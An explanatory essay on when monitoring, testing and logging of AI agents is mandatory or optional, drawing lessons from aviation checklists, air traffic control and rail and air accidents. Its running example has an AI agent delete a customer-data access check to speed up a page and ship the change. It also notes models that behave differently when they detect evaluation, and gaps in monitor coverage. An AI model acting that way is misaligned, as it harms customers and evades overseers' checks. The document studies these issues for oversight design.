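# Mandatory and discretionary monitoring, evaluation and logging of AI systems

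## What makes monitoring of an AI system mandatory or optional?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) can monitor a system while it works, test it before and after release, and keep records of what it did. Some of these checks are mandatory because a law, an internal rule or the system's construction requires them. Others are discretionary, so the people doing the work may choose to leave them out. The difference matters more as AI systems do more on their own. AI agents are systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as code, files or web access. The share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or making financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, according to *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026).

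Suppose a company that runs an online shop gives an agent access to the shop's code, and a developer asks the agent to speed up a slow page. The agent reads the relevant files and rewrites some of them. To save time, it deletes the check that stops customers from opening each other's orders. The company's automatic tests still pass, so the agent submits the change, which goes live that evening. The page is now fast, but the shop leaks personal data.

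### What each kind of check gives

Evaluation means testing a system's abilities or behaviour under set conditions, before or after release. The shop might have given the agent a hundred practice tasks before giving it the real code, including a few with access checks that a careless programmer would delete. The company would learn from a good result how careful the agent usually is, but not what it did on this particular evening. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 87 papers and three workshops at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several reasons for this gap. Testers mostly work in controlled settings that lack the variety of real use. The same input can produce different behaviour on different occasions. Companies embed models in larger systems and workflows, which the most common tests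 do not measure. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently at other times.

Monitoring means watching what a system does, as it acts or soon after, to detect and stop harmful behaviour. At the shop, the monitor might be a second AI model that reads every command the agent issues, or a colleague who reads each change before it goes live. A monitor can also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls for this so that signs of an unsafe plan are found before the agent carries it out. Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" more broadly, for any measurement after release, including evaluation. The narrower sense separates monitoring from evaluation, and a company can cut one without the other. For example, it may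 test a model every quarter but never check what the model does in daily use.

Logging means keeping a record of what a system received, did and produced, whether or not anyone reads it. A complete log of the agent's work would contain the deleted line and the time of the deletion, but the leak would continue until somebody opened the file. How useful a log is afterwards depends on what it contains. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* proposes picking one recent case and trying to reconstruct it from the records within a set time, perhaps 72 hours. The reconstruction needs the input, the output, the action that followed and any human edits, all with times. It also needs the version of the model then running, its instructions and settings, the origin of the main inputs, and the name of the person responsible for review. The article gives the hypothetical example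 of a firm that can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no dated record of why its software ranked one customer's complaint as low priority. In the shop's case, a record of the deleted line would not be enough, because investigators would also want to know which version of the agent deleted it, on what instruction, and who approved the change.

Oversight is the ability to detect a problem in time, with the authority and means to act on it. Tests, logs and monitors contribute to oversight, but a company can have all of them and still lack it. For example, the shop's monitor might detect the deleted line and send a message to a shared inbox. The change will still go live if the person who reads the message cannot block the release or does not know whether she is allowed to. At the NIST workshops, one participant asked who could act on anything that monitoring found, and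 another found it unclear what the plan was after a monitor flagged an anomaly.

### Who may still decline

Monitoring can be mandatory because of a law, an organisation's internal rule, or the way the system is built. Each of these binds some people and leaves monitoring optional for others.

Laws on AI mostly bind companies. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, provides for the automatic recording of events in high-risk systems. If a duty like this covered the shop's agent, the company would have to keep logs, but unless the law also required someone to read them, the company could decide whether anyone did. It might leave that decision to the team, which might leave it to the developer on duty. A check can therefore be mandatory for a company but optional for its staff. Discretion also remains when a law or rule covers only "high-risk" systems or "significant" changes, because whoever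 classifies them can often avoid the check by choosing the lower class. The Regulatory Review suggests a definition that leaves less room for discretion, under which a case counts as AI-influenced when a model's output changed a consequential step, compared with the process that would otherwise have run.

A company's internal rules bind its staff, but the company can change or suspend them. The shop might require a second developer to approve every change that the agent makes. A manager might grant a waiver, which is recorded permission to skip a required check for a stated reason and a limited time. Because waivers are recorded, someone can later count them and ask why there are so many. A developer who clicks "approve" without reading the change leaves a worse record, because it shows a check that never took place. Staff can also work where the rules don't apply. Rao and colleagues describe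 workplaces where employees have authorised AI tools but take some queries to personal accounts, which the employer cannot see.

Software can enforce monitoring so that the person doing the work cannot opt out. If the shop's software refuses any change that the monitor has not cleared, the developer cannot skip the monitor, even when she is in a hurry. The choice then belongs to whoever can alter the settings and whoever decides whether to have the mechanism at all, often the customer. A vendor may offer monitoring as an extra, and one workshop participant pointed out that without customers' buy-in there is no incentive to pay for it. Customers have even more freedom with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. If a customer runs a copy on its own machines, monitors in the model developer's service do not cover that copy.

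Srikumar and Nguyen argue that monitoring exists for the failures that designers cannot predict. Some engineers would rather limit an agent's capabilities or confine it to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and would see little need to watch it. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that such constraints matter, but reply that relying on them alone assumes designers can predict the failures. The shop's case supports their argument. A sandbox could have kept the agent away from the customer database, but the deleted line was in a file that the agent was allowed to edit.

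When monitoring is optional, people often have ordinary reasons to skip it. Participants in NIST workshops cited the cost of comprehensive monitoring, a shortage of qualified staff and pressure to move fast. Srikumar and Nguyen go further and claim that engineering budgets, not risk, currently drive decisions on what to monitor. Neither source shows how often companies skip monitoring, because Srikumar and Nguyen cite no survey for their claim and the NIST workshops collected opinions rather than counts.

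### Checks that lapse under load

Some duties are written as mandatory but are set aside when people are busy. A carefully worded example appears in Order JO 7110.65 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, which governs the work of US air traffic controllers. The current text, edition BB with its third change, took effect on 9 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

The FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control* gives first priority to keeping aircraft apart and issuing safety alerts, which warn pilots that they are unsafely close to terrain, an obstruction or another aircraft. "Additional services" rank below these duties. In the FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026), these include traffic advisories (notices of other aircraft nearby), notices that an aircraft is 300 feet or more off its assigned altitude, weather assistance, bird information, and surveillance of aircraft in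 a holding pattern.

The order describes these services as "not optional" for the controller and, in the same sentence, as "required when the work situation permits". It lists what may prevent them: the volume of traffic, a congested radio frequency, poor surveillance, the controller's workload, more important duties, and the physical inability to scan for and detect the situation in question. The controller judges whether any of this applies. Under the glossary, the controller has "complete discretion" in the particular case and need not tell the pilot why a service was left out or answer questions about it.

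This arrangement is reasonable because one person on one frequency cannot do everything at once. If a rule demanded every service at all times, controllers would still have to drop some, and each would decide privately which. The FAA's ranking sets the order in advance and puts preventing collisions first. The drawback is that a service may be omitted when it is most useful. Heavy traffic is one of the listed grounds for omitting a traffic advisory, and it is also when a pilot is most likely to have another aircraft close by. A pilot who hears nothing can't tell whether no aircraft is near or the controller has no time to mention one.

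It is also hard to tell from a single rule whether a check is mandatory. The order's paragraph on traffic advisories reads as an instruction to issue them whenever the controller judges that aircraft may come closer together than the minimum separation, with no exception for workload. Only the glossary lists advisories among the services that workload can displace. Even the safety alert, a first-priority duty, is required only if the controller is aware of the danger. Similarly, a company rule that staff must report any harmful act by an AI agent doesn't require anyone to look for such acts.

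The shop's equivalent would be an instruction to review the agent's changes as far as workload allows. The developers would comply with it by reading nearly all the changes in a quiet week and few in the week before the holiday sales, when they are all busy and the agent is submitting more changes than ever.

### Coverage, delay and failure

Coverage is the share of a system's activity that a monitor examines. If a monitor reads 90 of every 100 changes, coverage is 90%. The share of dangerous events it covers can be far lower, since the ten unread changes may be the urgent ones that someone pushed through at night.

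Monitoring varies in depth as well as breadth. The AI company Anthropic uses what it calls constitutional classifiers, automatic filters that detect policy violations in a model's output as it appears. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computation these filters need from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more thorough, compute-intensive analysis only on the small share that the light check flags. The thorough analysis therefore never examines violations that the light check misses.

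Asynchronous monitoring reviews an action minutes or days after it happens, so it cannot block the action. Whether that is enough depends on whether the harm can be undone. A developer who reads the agent's change the next morning can restore the deleted line in a minute, but she cannot take back the order histories that strangers opened overnight. Srikumar and Nguyen mention a real case from March 2026, when an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

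A check that a company's rules make mandatory can still be optional in practice if the system keeps running when its monitor fails. A fail-closed system halts when its monitor stops working, while a fail-open system continues without monitoring. Suppose the shop's monitor crashes at two in the morning. If the system fails closed, the agent stops until someone repairs the monitor, and the company loses a night's work. If it fails open, the work continues and every change goes live without a check, even though nobody decided to skip the check and no waiver records that it was skipped.

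### A test of oversight

A check amounts to oversight only if it happens when it is most needed, and if someone sees the result in time and can act on it.

A log that the law requires fails this test if nobody opens it. A voluntary monitor passes as long as it examines every change, alerts a developer within minutes and lets her stop the release. But the company can still switch it off, and has most reason to do so when releases are late and the queue of changes is long. Traffic advisories do well on two of the questions, since the pilot hears the warning at once and can respond to it, but the warning may not come when the sky is crowded.

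Averages are poor evidence of whether monitoring is mandatory. If a company reports that its developers reviewed 95% of an agent's changes over a year, an outsider would still need to know when the other 5% went through, how long the reviews took, and whether the reviewers could stop a release.

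## What happens to safety checks in a cockpit when the crew is busy?

Air traffic controllers are allowed to omit traffic advisories when their workload is too high, but airline pilots have less freedom with their checklists. Under Northwest Airlines' 1987 manual, the captain could choose a suitable moment to call for a checklist but could not skip it, and if the call was late, the first officer had to ask about it. Pilots still skip such checks, so cockpits are a good place to study how well a written requirement keeps busy crews from skipping them.

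### Sixty flights from the jump seat

Between 2005 and 2008, Ben Berman, an airline pilot and researcher, sat behind the crews of 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and recorded every deviation he saw from the airlines' written procedures. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, a NASA report by Dismukes and Berman (2010), analyses his notes. The crews had agreed to be observed, which if anything should have made them more careful. Dismukes and Berman call what he recorded deviations rather than errors because some were trivial and the circumstances may have justified others. Only one observer could go on each flight, so they could not test whether a second observer would have recorded the same deviations.

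On most of these flights, a pilot first set a group of switches in a fixed order, a procedure known as a flow. For the checklist that followed, one pilot read out the most important items, and the other looked at each one and answered with its setting. Monitoring in a cockpit means keeping track of the aircraft's position, its systems and the other pilot's actions. It includes standard callouts, such as "1,000 feet to go" as the aircraft nears its assigned altitude.

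Berman counted 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight, ranging from 1 to 38. Of these, 194 involved checklists, 391 involved monitoring, and 314 involved what the report calls primary procedures, such as setting up the aircraft's systems, programming the autopilot and coordinating with air traffic control. The table shows the checklist and monitoring deviations in Dismukes and Berman, and how many of them somebody noticed and corrected.

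| Kind | What the pilots did | Seen | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Used the list to set the switches, instead of checking them after a flow | 48 | 1 |
| Checklist | Answered without looking, or before looking properly | 43 | 7 |
| Checklist | Left out an item, or did it wrongly or in part | 42 | 6 |
| Checklist | Started the list at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Checklist | Recited the list from memory | 17 | 0 |
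| Checklist | Did not call for the list | 13 | 10 |
| Monitoring | Made a callout late or not at all | 211 | 12 |
| Monitoring | Skipped a required verification | 113 | 1 |
| Monitoring | Did not watch the aircraft's state or position | 67 | 9 |

Dismukes and Berman put the rate of these deviations at probably well below 1% of the opportunities, because a flight at one airline involved 197 checklist challenges and responses, and each could go wrong in several ways. But the rate varied widely between checks. They estimate that pilots missed the "1,000 feet to go" callout about a third of the time, usually because they made it only after an automatic chime had prompted them. The callout is meant to be independent of the chime, which may not sound if someone has set the automation wrongly.

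### Who caught the deviations

Checklists and monitoring exist to catch mistakes, but Dismukes and Berman call their record "disquieting". Of the 899 deviations, 161 (18%) were corrected. Captains corrected 64, first officers 65 and air traffic controllers 17. Berman, who was observing the flights, corrected 11 that might otherwise have gone uncorrected. Flight attendants and aircraft systems corrected two each.

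The detection rate was 35% for deviations in primary procedures, 14% for those in checklists and under 6% for those in monitoring. This order is to be expected, because a wrongly set system often shows up on a display or in the aircraft's behaviour, while a skipped check leaves no trace. Other researchers had found higher overall rates, 36% on airline flights and 63% in a simulator. Dismukes and Berman attribute part of the gap to having counted very minor deviations, which a pilot might reasonably let pass.

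Captains also corrected more of the flying pilot's deviations when they were the monitoring pilot (27.9%) than first officers did (12.1%). It is unclear from these counts whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet more often. In earlier simulator studies, pilots who had not challenged an error most often said they had noticed it but thought it too minor to mention. First officers in those studies were also less likely to speak up if doing so would embarrass the captain.

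Dismukes and Berman traced the outcomes of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights and found that 89% had no effect beyond weakening a safeguard. Another 44 left the aircraft with a problem the crew had to notice and correct, such as a wrong speed or a misconfigured system.

The worst results came on approaches to land. Eleven of the 60 approaches were at some point "unstabilized", meaning that the aircraft's speed, path, engine power or configuration was outside the airline's limits. Eight were still unstabilized at the last permitted height, and the crews landed anyway instead of climbing away for another attempt. All eight crews brought the aircraft within limits before touchdown, one only at 200 feet. During some of these approaches, monitoring pilots omitted required callouts when the flying pilot had least attention to spare. Dismukes and Berman suggest that the monitoring pilots may have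 assumed the flying pilot already knew, or may not have wanted to distract someone who was overloaded.

### Whether busier crews did worse

Berman did not measure workload, so the evidence for a link between workload and missed checks is indirect, and some of it does not support one. Crews on the fifteen flights that were running late did not deviate significantly more than the others. By contrast, the NTSB (the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents) had found in 1994 that 55% of the flights in accidents attributed to crew error were late.

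Comparing phases of flight gives some support for an effect of workload. Climb and descent each accounted for about 23% of all deviations, while cruise accounted for only 8%, even though it usually lasts longer. Pilots have more to do during climb and descent, but they also have more checks to omit. Dismukes and Berman found that checklist deviations were roughly proportional to the number of checklist items in each phase.

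Dismukes and Berman counted 63 checklist deviations during descent and approach, when one airline's checklists have 41 challenges and responses. They counted 17 during taxiing in and parking, when the checklists have 45. Per item, deviations were about four times as common before landing as after it. This comparison is rough, since the item counts come from one aircraft type and the deviations from all 60 flights, but it fits their view that the crew's other tasks at the time contributed to the deviations.

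Whether the pilots had flown together before made a clearer difference. Crews on their first day together averaged 18.6 deviations, compared with 13.9 for other crews. Crews on their first flight together averaged 22.4, though there were only eight such flights and the difference was only marginally significant. Two pilots who have worked together for some days probably coordinate better and find it easier to correct each other.

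### How a check drops out

Dismukes and Berman attribute the lapses to the limits of attention and memory. They call their explanations "somewhat speculative" because they could not ask the crews about particular deviations.

When a busy crew misses a safety check, the cause is often an interruption. Pilots can't give two tasks their full attention at once, so they switch between them and may lose track of one while doing the other. Suppose a first officer is halfway down a checklist when a controller calls with a new route. He answers, enters the route and resumes the list one line too far down, skipping an item. A pilot may also postpone an item because it is too early to do it. He must then remember it while doing something else, perhaps with nothing in front of him as a reminder. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to carry out an intention later.

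Some pilots make their own reminders. They turn on the taxi light when a controller clears them to land, so that they can later tell from the switch whether they have clearance. This works only if the pilot looks at the switch before touchdown. Berman saw several pilots use the method, but only one checked the switch at a fixed point in the approach.

Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003) found memory failures by pilots in about 6% (75 of 1,299) of randomly sampled reports to a US incident database. They sorted the failures into four themes: monitoring, missing cues, capture by habit, and poorly formed intentions. The 6% is a share of reports, not flights, and pilots cannot report lapses they never noticed.

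Habit makes an omission hard to notice. A pilot who has set the same switch on thousands of flights, perhaps as recently as a few hours ago, can mistake a memory of an earlier flight for a memory of the current one. The spoken response to a checklist item can become just as automatic. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a pilot who glances quickly at the six switches and two selectors of the air panel. When the first officer reads out "Pressurization?", the pilot looks at one selector and replies "Set".

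A pilot can also look straight at a switch and fail to notice that it is in the wrong position, which Dismukes and Berman call "looking without seeing". The switch has been set correctly on nearly every earlier flight, so the pilot expects it to be correct and perceives it that way, especially in a hurried glance. They add that a gaze of less than 300 milliseconds is too short to take in the information properly.

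They link this weakness to the crash of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 in 2005. Someone, apparently a maintenance worker, had left the pressurisation control on manual. The pilots missed it in their preflight procedures and again on two checklists. They then seem to have mistaken the cabin altitude warning for a different alarm, and kept climbing until they passed out from lack of oxygen. All 121 people on board died.

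Monitoring is easy to give up because skipping it usually has no immediate effect. Poor handling of the controls shows up at once, for instance in a bounced landing, but a pilot who stops watching the altimeter usually notices no consequence because the autopilot almost always levels off at the right height. Skipping the check also saves time immediately, so the habit can fade over months without anyone noticing. In their earlier work on accidents, Dismukes and Berman found that monitoring often dropped off as the crew's workload grew.

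### Three take-offs without flaps

On 16 August 1987 Northwest Airlines flight 255 crashed just after take-off from Detroit with its flaps and slats still retracted. These movable surfaces on the rear and front edges of the wings give extra lift at low speed. The NTSB's *Crash on takeoff, Northwest Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1987) reconstructs how three safeguards failed.

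The first officer normally extended the flaps soon after the aircraft left the parking area, but that evening he was busy with other tasks at that point. The airport had changed its runway direction, so he had to listen to a new recorded bulletin. The captain then asked whether they could use the runway the controller had assigned, the shortest of the three available, and the first officer had to look up the weight limit in a manual. Meanwhile the captain missed a turn, and they needed a new route. The flight was also behind schedule, its final destination had a night curfew, and a storm threatened to delay it further.

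By the time the first officer had finished with the manual, the aircraft was well past the point where he would usually have extended the flaps. The NTSB could not establish why he didn't extend them, but it thought he might have believed the flaps were already extended, because they always had been by then. He might also have deliberately waited in case the new runway required a different setting. The captain had no reason to know, since the procedure did not require the first officer to tell him.

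The pilots should have caught the omission with the taxi checklist, whose first item required both of them to check the flap setting and say it aloud, but they never ran it. The NTSB noticed that the crew's other checklists before take-off each had a natural prompt: closing the cabin door, starting the last engine, and reaching the line at the edge of the runway. The taxi checklist had none, because a crew could run it at any time on the way to the runway. If something delayed it, the pilots could easily believe they had already finished it.

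Until eight months before the crash, a second checklist would have given the crew another chance to notice that the flaps were up. The airline had added the flaps to the taxi checklist in May 1985 while also keeping them on the list that crews ran just before take-off. It had always meant the overlap to be temporary, and in December 1986, with the FAA's approval, it removed the later item. This saved crews a repeated check but left the taxi checklist as the only procedure by which they could discover that the flaps were up.

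The last safeguard was an automatic warning that should have sounded when the pilots applied take-off power with the flaps retracted. It stayed silent because part of the warning unit had no electricity. The NTSB traced the power loss to a circuit breaker but could not determine why the breaker had cut the power. Someone might have opened it, it might have tripped unnoticed, or its contacts might have failed to conduct although it looked closed. The unit's failure light responded only to internal faults, not to a loss of external power, so the pilots saw nothing wrong and the take-off could proceed without the warning. A checklist also included inspecting the circuit breakers, but the first officer spent no more than two seconds on that inspection.

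The aircraft flew for 14 seconds and climbed about 45 feet before its left wing hit a light pole. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The NTSB calculated that the aircraft would have cleared the pole by at least 400 feet if the crew had extended the slats, even with the flaps still up.

*Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) describes two accidents similar to the Detroit crash. In August 1988 the crew of a Boeing 727 took off from Dallas without setting the flaps, and the warning failed. The same thing happened in Madrid on 20 August 2008 to the crew of an MD-82, the type that had crashed at Detroit. In five of 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist.

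Safety layers such as a pilot's memory and a checklist may not fail independently. Suppose a pilot forgets the flaps on one take-off in 10,000, and a crew misses the flaps item on one checklist in 100. If the two failures were unrelated, they would coincide once in a million take-offs. But at Detroit the same distractions could account for both. In that case, the checklist is most likely to fail on the flights where the pilot has forgotten the flaps, and the two failures may coincide on nearly one take-off in 10,000. The warning was a more independent layer because workload does not affect a circuit, but it could stop working some time before anyone needed it.

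### Testing the warning

A hidden fault lasts until somebody tests for it. After the Detroit crash, some airlines began requiring DC-9-82 crews to test the take-off warning before every flight, and the NTSB supported changing the manufacturer's checklist for the same purpose. According to *Safety Pilot Landmark Accidents*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the FAA then required a test before each take-off.

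The test shortens the time a failed warning system can go unnoticed but, as the NTSB pointed out, it cannot reveal a fault that arises afterward. The crew must also remember to do the test before departure, and the interruptions that make pilots forget the flaps can make them forget the test. The NTSB therefore also wanted the failure light to come on when the unit lost power, and *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* asked the FAA to require a modification of the light. Nobody has to remember to perform a test for the light to work, though a pilot must still notice it. The Madrid accident came 21 years after the one in Detroit, so the changes did not rule out a repetition.

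### When the backup becomes the main check

A reliable warning can also weaken the check it is supposed to back up. At the NTSB's hearing on Detroit, a professor from the University of Miami described what researchers called "primary backup inversion". Pilots are supposed to rely on their own vigilance first and use the machine as a backup, but over time they begin to wait for the machine. In his example, pilots waited for the altitude alert to sound before calling out "a thousand to go". Two decades later, Berman counted 137 cases in which crews omitted this callout or made it only after the chime.

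In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested in a laboratory whether people relax in this way. Forty people worked through four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulation. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to detect themselves. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

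After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability detected its failures substantially less often than those whose automation's reliability kept changing. When participants only had to watch the systems, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So they were able to see the failures, but missed them when they had other work to do and the automation behaved steadily enough for them to stop checking it.

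The simulator sessions ran on a personal computer and a missed malfunction put nobody in danger, so they were very different from flying an airliner. But the participants were in a similar position to the developer in the online shop, who is expected to check an AI agent's work while doing her own. A trial in which reviewers have no other task would probably overstate how many of the agent's errors she would catch on a normal working day.

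### Whether better pilots would have kept the checks

One could blame these lapses on poor pilots and argue that airlines need stricter discipline rather than a theory of attention. An NTSB author, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation (1989), attributed the Detroit accident to human error and remarked that for some people this might be enough of an explanation.

Some evidence supports the objection. The NTSB judged that the Detroit crew performed below the standard of an airline crew that day. They had taxied past their gate on arrival, left the weather radar on, and failed to change radio frequency when told to. The captain had left the first officer to start most of the checklists, so there was no backup when the first officer became distracted. The NTSB also thought none of the evening's distractions was extraordinary for pilots of their experience. Some crews in Berman's data also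 did consistently better than others. Crews with many deviations before take-off tended to have many afterwards (a correlation of 0.54), and on 31 of the 60 flights he saw no more than two checklist deviations.

An airline could hardly have identified the Detroit pilots as poor ones in advance. The captain had 31 years of service, and one first officer said he had a reputation as "a strict, by-the-book pilot". Colleagues said that he always used the checklist. Captains had graded the Detroit first officer average or better, with one early exception. Experience also made little difference on the 60 flights that Berman watched. Pilots in their first year in a position and aircraft type made about as many deviations as the rest, and every flight had at least one. However, the airlines in the study hired only experienced pilots, so the result may not hold at smaller companies.

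The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that both experts and novices become complacent about automation, and that simple practice does not overcome this. It also found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, a related tendency to make mistakes when an automated aid is imperfect.

Stricter discipline would probably still help. A psychologist told the Detroit hearing that, in NASA's simulator studies, crews that ran their checklists as prescribed tended to perform better. Dismukes and Berman also regard discipline as essential, but not sufficient. They think most of the deviations were unintentional, and a pilot who believes he has already run a checklist will not respond to an order to run it.

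Airlines can also undermine their own rules. Dismukes and Berman warn that if a company demands exact compliance while pressing crews to save fuel and leave on time, pilots will treat the written procedure as a formality. They argue that when crews routinely break a limit, the company should either change it or enforce it and explain why it allows no exceptions.

At Detroit, the manual already required the steps that would have prevented the crash. The captain had to call for the taxi checklist, the first officer had to ask about it if the captain didn't call, and both had to read out the flap setting. A new rule that crews must run the taxi checklist would have added nothing. If the failure light had responded to the loss of power, it could have warned the pilots even though both believed they had finished the checklist.

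## How do organisations come to run with a safety layer switched off?

The pilots at Detroit missed the flaps item by accident, but their airline had deliberately removed the later check, with the regulator's approval. Organisations often run without a safety layer, one of several defences against the same accident, because somebody decided they could. The layer may stay off for an evening or for years, and many of the people involved may know. Safety researchers have two well-known accounts of how this happens.

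### Practice that drifts towards the limit

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as moving within three boundaries: economic failure, a workload staff won't accept, and unsafe operation. Managers push for efficiency to avoid economic failure, while staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary.

Staff also vary how they do a job as conditions change from day to day. Rasmussen compares these small variations to the random movement of gas molecules. Without pressure to save time or money, the variations might cancel out, but people keep the ones that save either, so practice drifts in one direction.

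Extra defences are especially easy to lose in this way. Designers of hazardous systems provide several so that a single failure will not cause an accident, which also means that someone can drop one and see no effect. The remaining risk of an accident depends on which other defences have gone, and another department may be responsible for those. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. He traces the accident to decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, cargo, passenger numbers, scheduling and the crew's working patterns. Different people made these decisions at different times to save money, and none of them could see how the decisions would combine.

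Rasmussen also argues that hardly anyone follows written rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike by "working according to rule". After an accident, investigators will therefore easily find somebody who broke a rule by doing what everyone did. He thinks preventing this person's mistake would probably only have delayed the accident, because something else would have triggered it.

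That last claim is hard to test, because nobody can observe the accident that would have happened instead. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned his account into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift he described. This suggests that his account is coherent, but a simulation built on his assumptions cannot show that real organisations behave as he believed.

### A standard that moves

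In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Hours before the launch, engineers at the company that built its booster rockets had warned that cold weather put the rockets' rubber seals, the O-rings, at risk. NASA had known about problems with the seals for years. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) recounts that engineers tried repeated fixes, including a heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

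Vaughan found a cycle in these decisions. A sign of danger appeared, NASA officially acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Each review compared the latest evidence with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard for the O-ring joints loosened between 1977 and 1986 without NASA as an organisation realising it. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

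If a standard allows one millimetre of wear on a part and reviewers raise the limit by a fifth at each review, the limit will exceed five millimetres after nine reviews. Each reviewer approves only a small increase, and anyone who compares the latest decision only with the previous one will find it reasonable.

In Vaughan's account, people can depart from a safe standard without breaking any rules. She told Times Higher Education that what she had taken for violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules", and that the presidential commission on the accident had got this wrong.

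In Rasmussen's account, practice moves towards a fixed limit of safety, often through shortcuts that break a written rule. In Vaughan's, the organisation changes what it considers acceptable, and its staff comply with the current standard at every step. An auditor who compared daily work with the rule book would notice the shortcuts but might find nothing wrong at NASA, where the paperwork was in order. To find the problem there, she would have to compare the current standard with the original one.

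Rasmussen's drift needs steady pressure from cost or workload, so an organisation could slow it by easing that pressure. Vaughan's cycle can continue without much pressure, as long as each departure ends well. The two can also combine. A deadline gives people a reason to skip a safety layer once, and when nothing goes wrong, they find it easier to skip it again.

### Southall, 1997

On 19 September 1997 a high-speed train from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died. Two systems on the passenger train might have prevented the collision, but both were off.

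The Automatic Warning System sounded a horn in the cab when the train approached a signal at caution or danger, and applied the brakes if the driver did not respond. It had developed a fault, so staff had cut it out of the train's controls. The other system, Automatic Train Protection, monitored the train's speed and could stop it before a red signal. The operator, Great Western Trains, was trialling this system, but it was off for this journey.

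A rule against running without the warning system had existed in some form for almost twenty years. From April 1978, British Railways did not let trains enter service with the system isolated, or switched off, with a partial exception in its Southern Region. But a fault can appear after a train has entered service. The public inquiry, led by the engineer and lawyer John Uff, found that Railtrack, the company then in charge of the tracks, had no rule to prevent a high-speed train from running normally with the system isolated. The decision was therefore left to Great Western Trains, which had to weigh certain disruption to its timetable against a small risk that passengers could not see.

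Uff blamed the driver's failure to respond to two caution signals before the red one, but he also blamed the company for not repairing the warning system, not reacting when staff isolated it, and not managing the trial so that the train protection was in use. The loss of either system might have made little difference if the other had been working. Rasmussen describes this situation, in which people think they can do without each missing defence because they assume that others remain.

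The aftermath also fits his point about blame. According to The National Archives, the inquiry opened in February 1998 but adjourned because of legal proceedings against the company and the driver. Both faced manslaughter charges, which were dropped in July 1999, though the company pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence. The main hearing began on 20 September 1999, two years after the crash. Fifteen days later, trains collided at Ladbroke Grove on the same route into London. A faster inquiry might not have prevented that collision, but the prosecutions had delayed the examination of why both systems were off.

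### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Air traffic controllers in Zurich were responsible for both aircraft. In its 2004 report, Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, found several safety layers missing in the Zurich control room.

Two controllers were on the night shift, but one had gone to rest. The other was working at two workstations and guiding a delayed airliner to a nearby airport. Technicians were maintaining the radar system, which removed the visual warning that two aircraft were on course to come too close. An audible warning still worked, but nobody in the room noticed it. The maintenance had also put the main telephone lines out of service, and the backup line had a fault. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their screens and tried to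 call Zurich, but could not get through.

The Zurich controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Automatic equipment on the two aircraft called for the Russian aircraft to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The controller had acted late and without knowing the instructions the equipment was giving the pilots, and so undermined the last working safety layer.

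Different people had removed the other layers. The controllers arranged the rest breaks among themselves, and the BFU found that managers had tolerated this for years. Technicians and their managers decided on the maintenance, and nobody clearly told the controller what it would switch off. The custom of working alone resembles Vaughan's cycle, since many quiet nights had made it seem normal, but unlike NASA's acceptance of the O-ring problem, it did not rest on a series of formal reviews.

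Each choice was also easy to defend, because controllers get tired at night and technicians should work on radar when there is little traffic. But both choices depended on the same quiet hours, so the two layers were likely to be missing together, like the first officer's memory and the checklist at Detroit.

### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018 a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system and was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The NTSB's investigation, completed in 2019, found that Uber had disabled the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, to prevent the two systems from interfering with each other.

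Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to identify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding to an emergency, because false alarms could make the car brake hard. The company relied on the human operator to step in, but she was looking at her phone for much of the journey and looked up too late.

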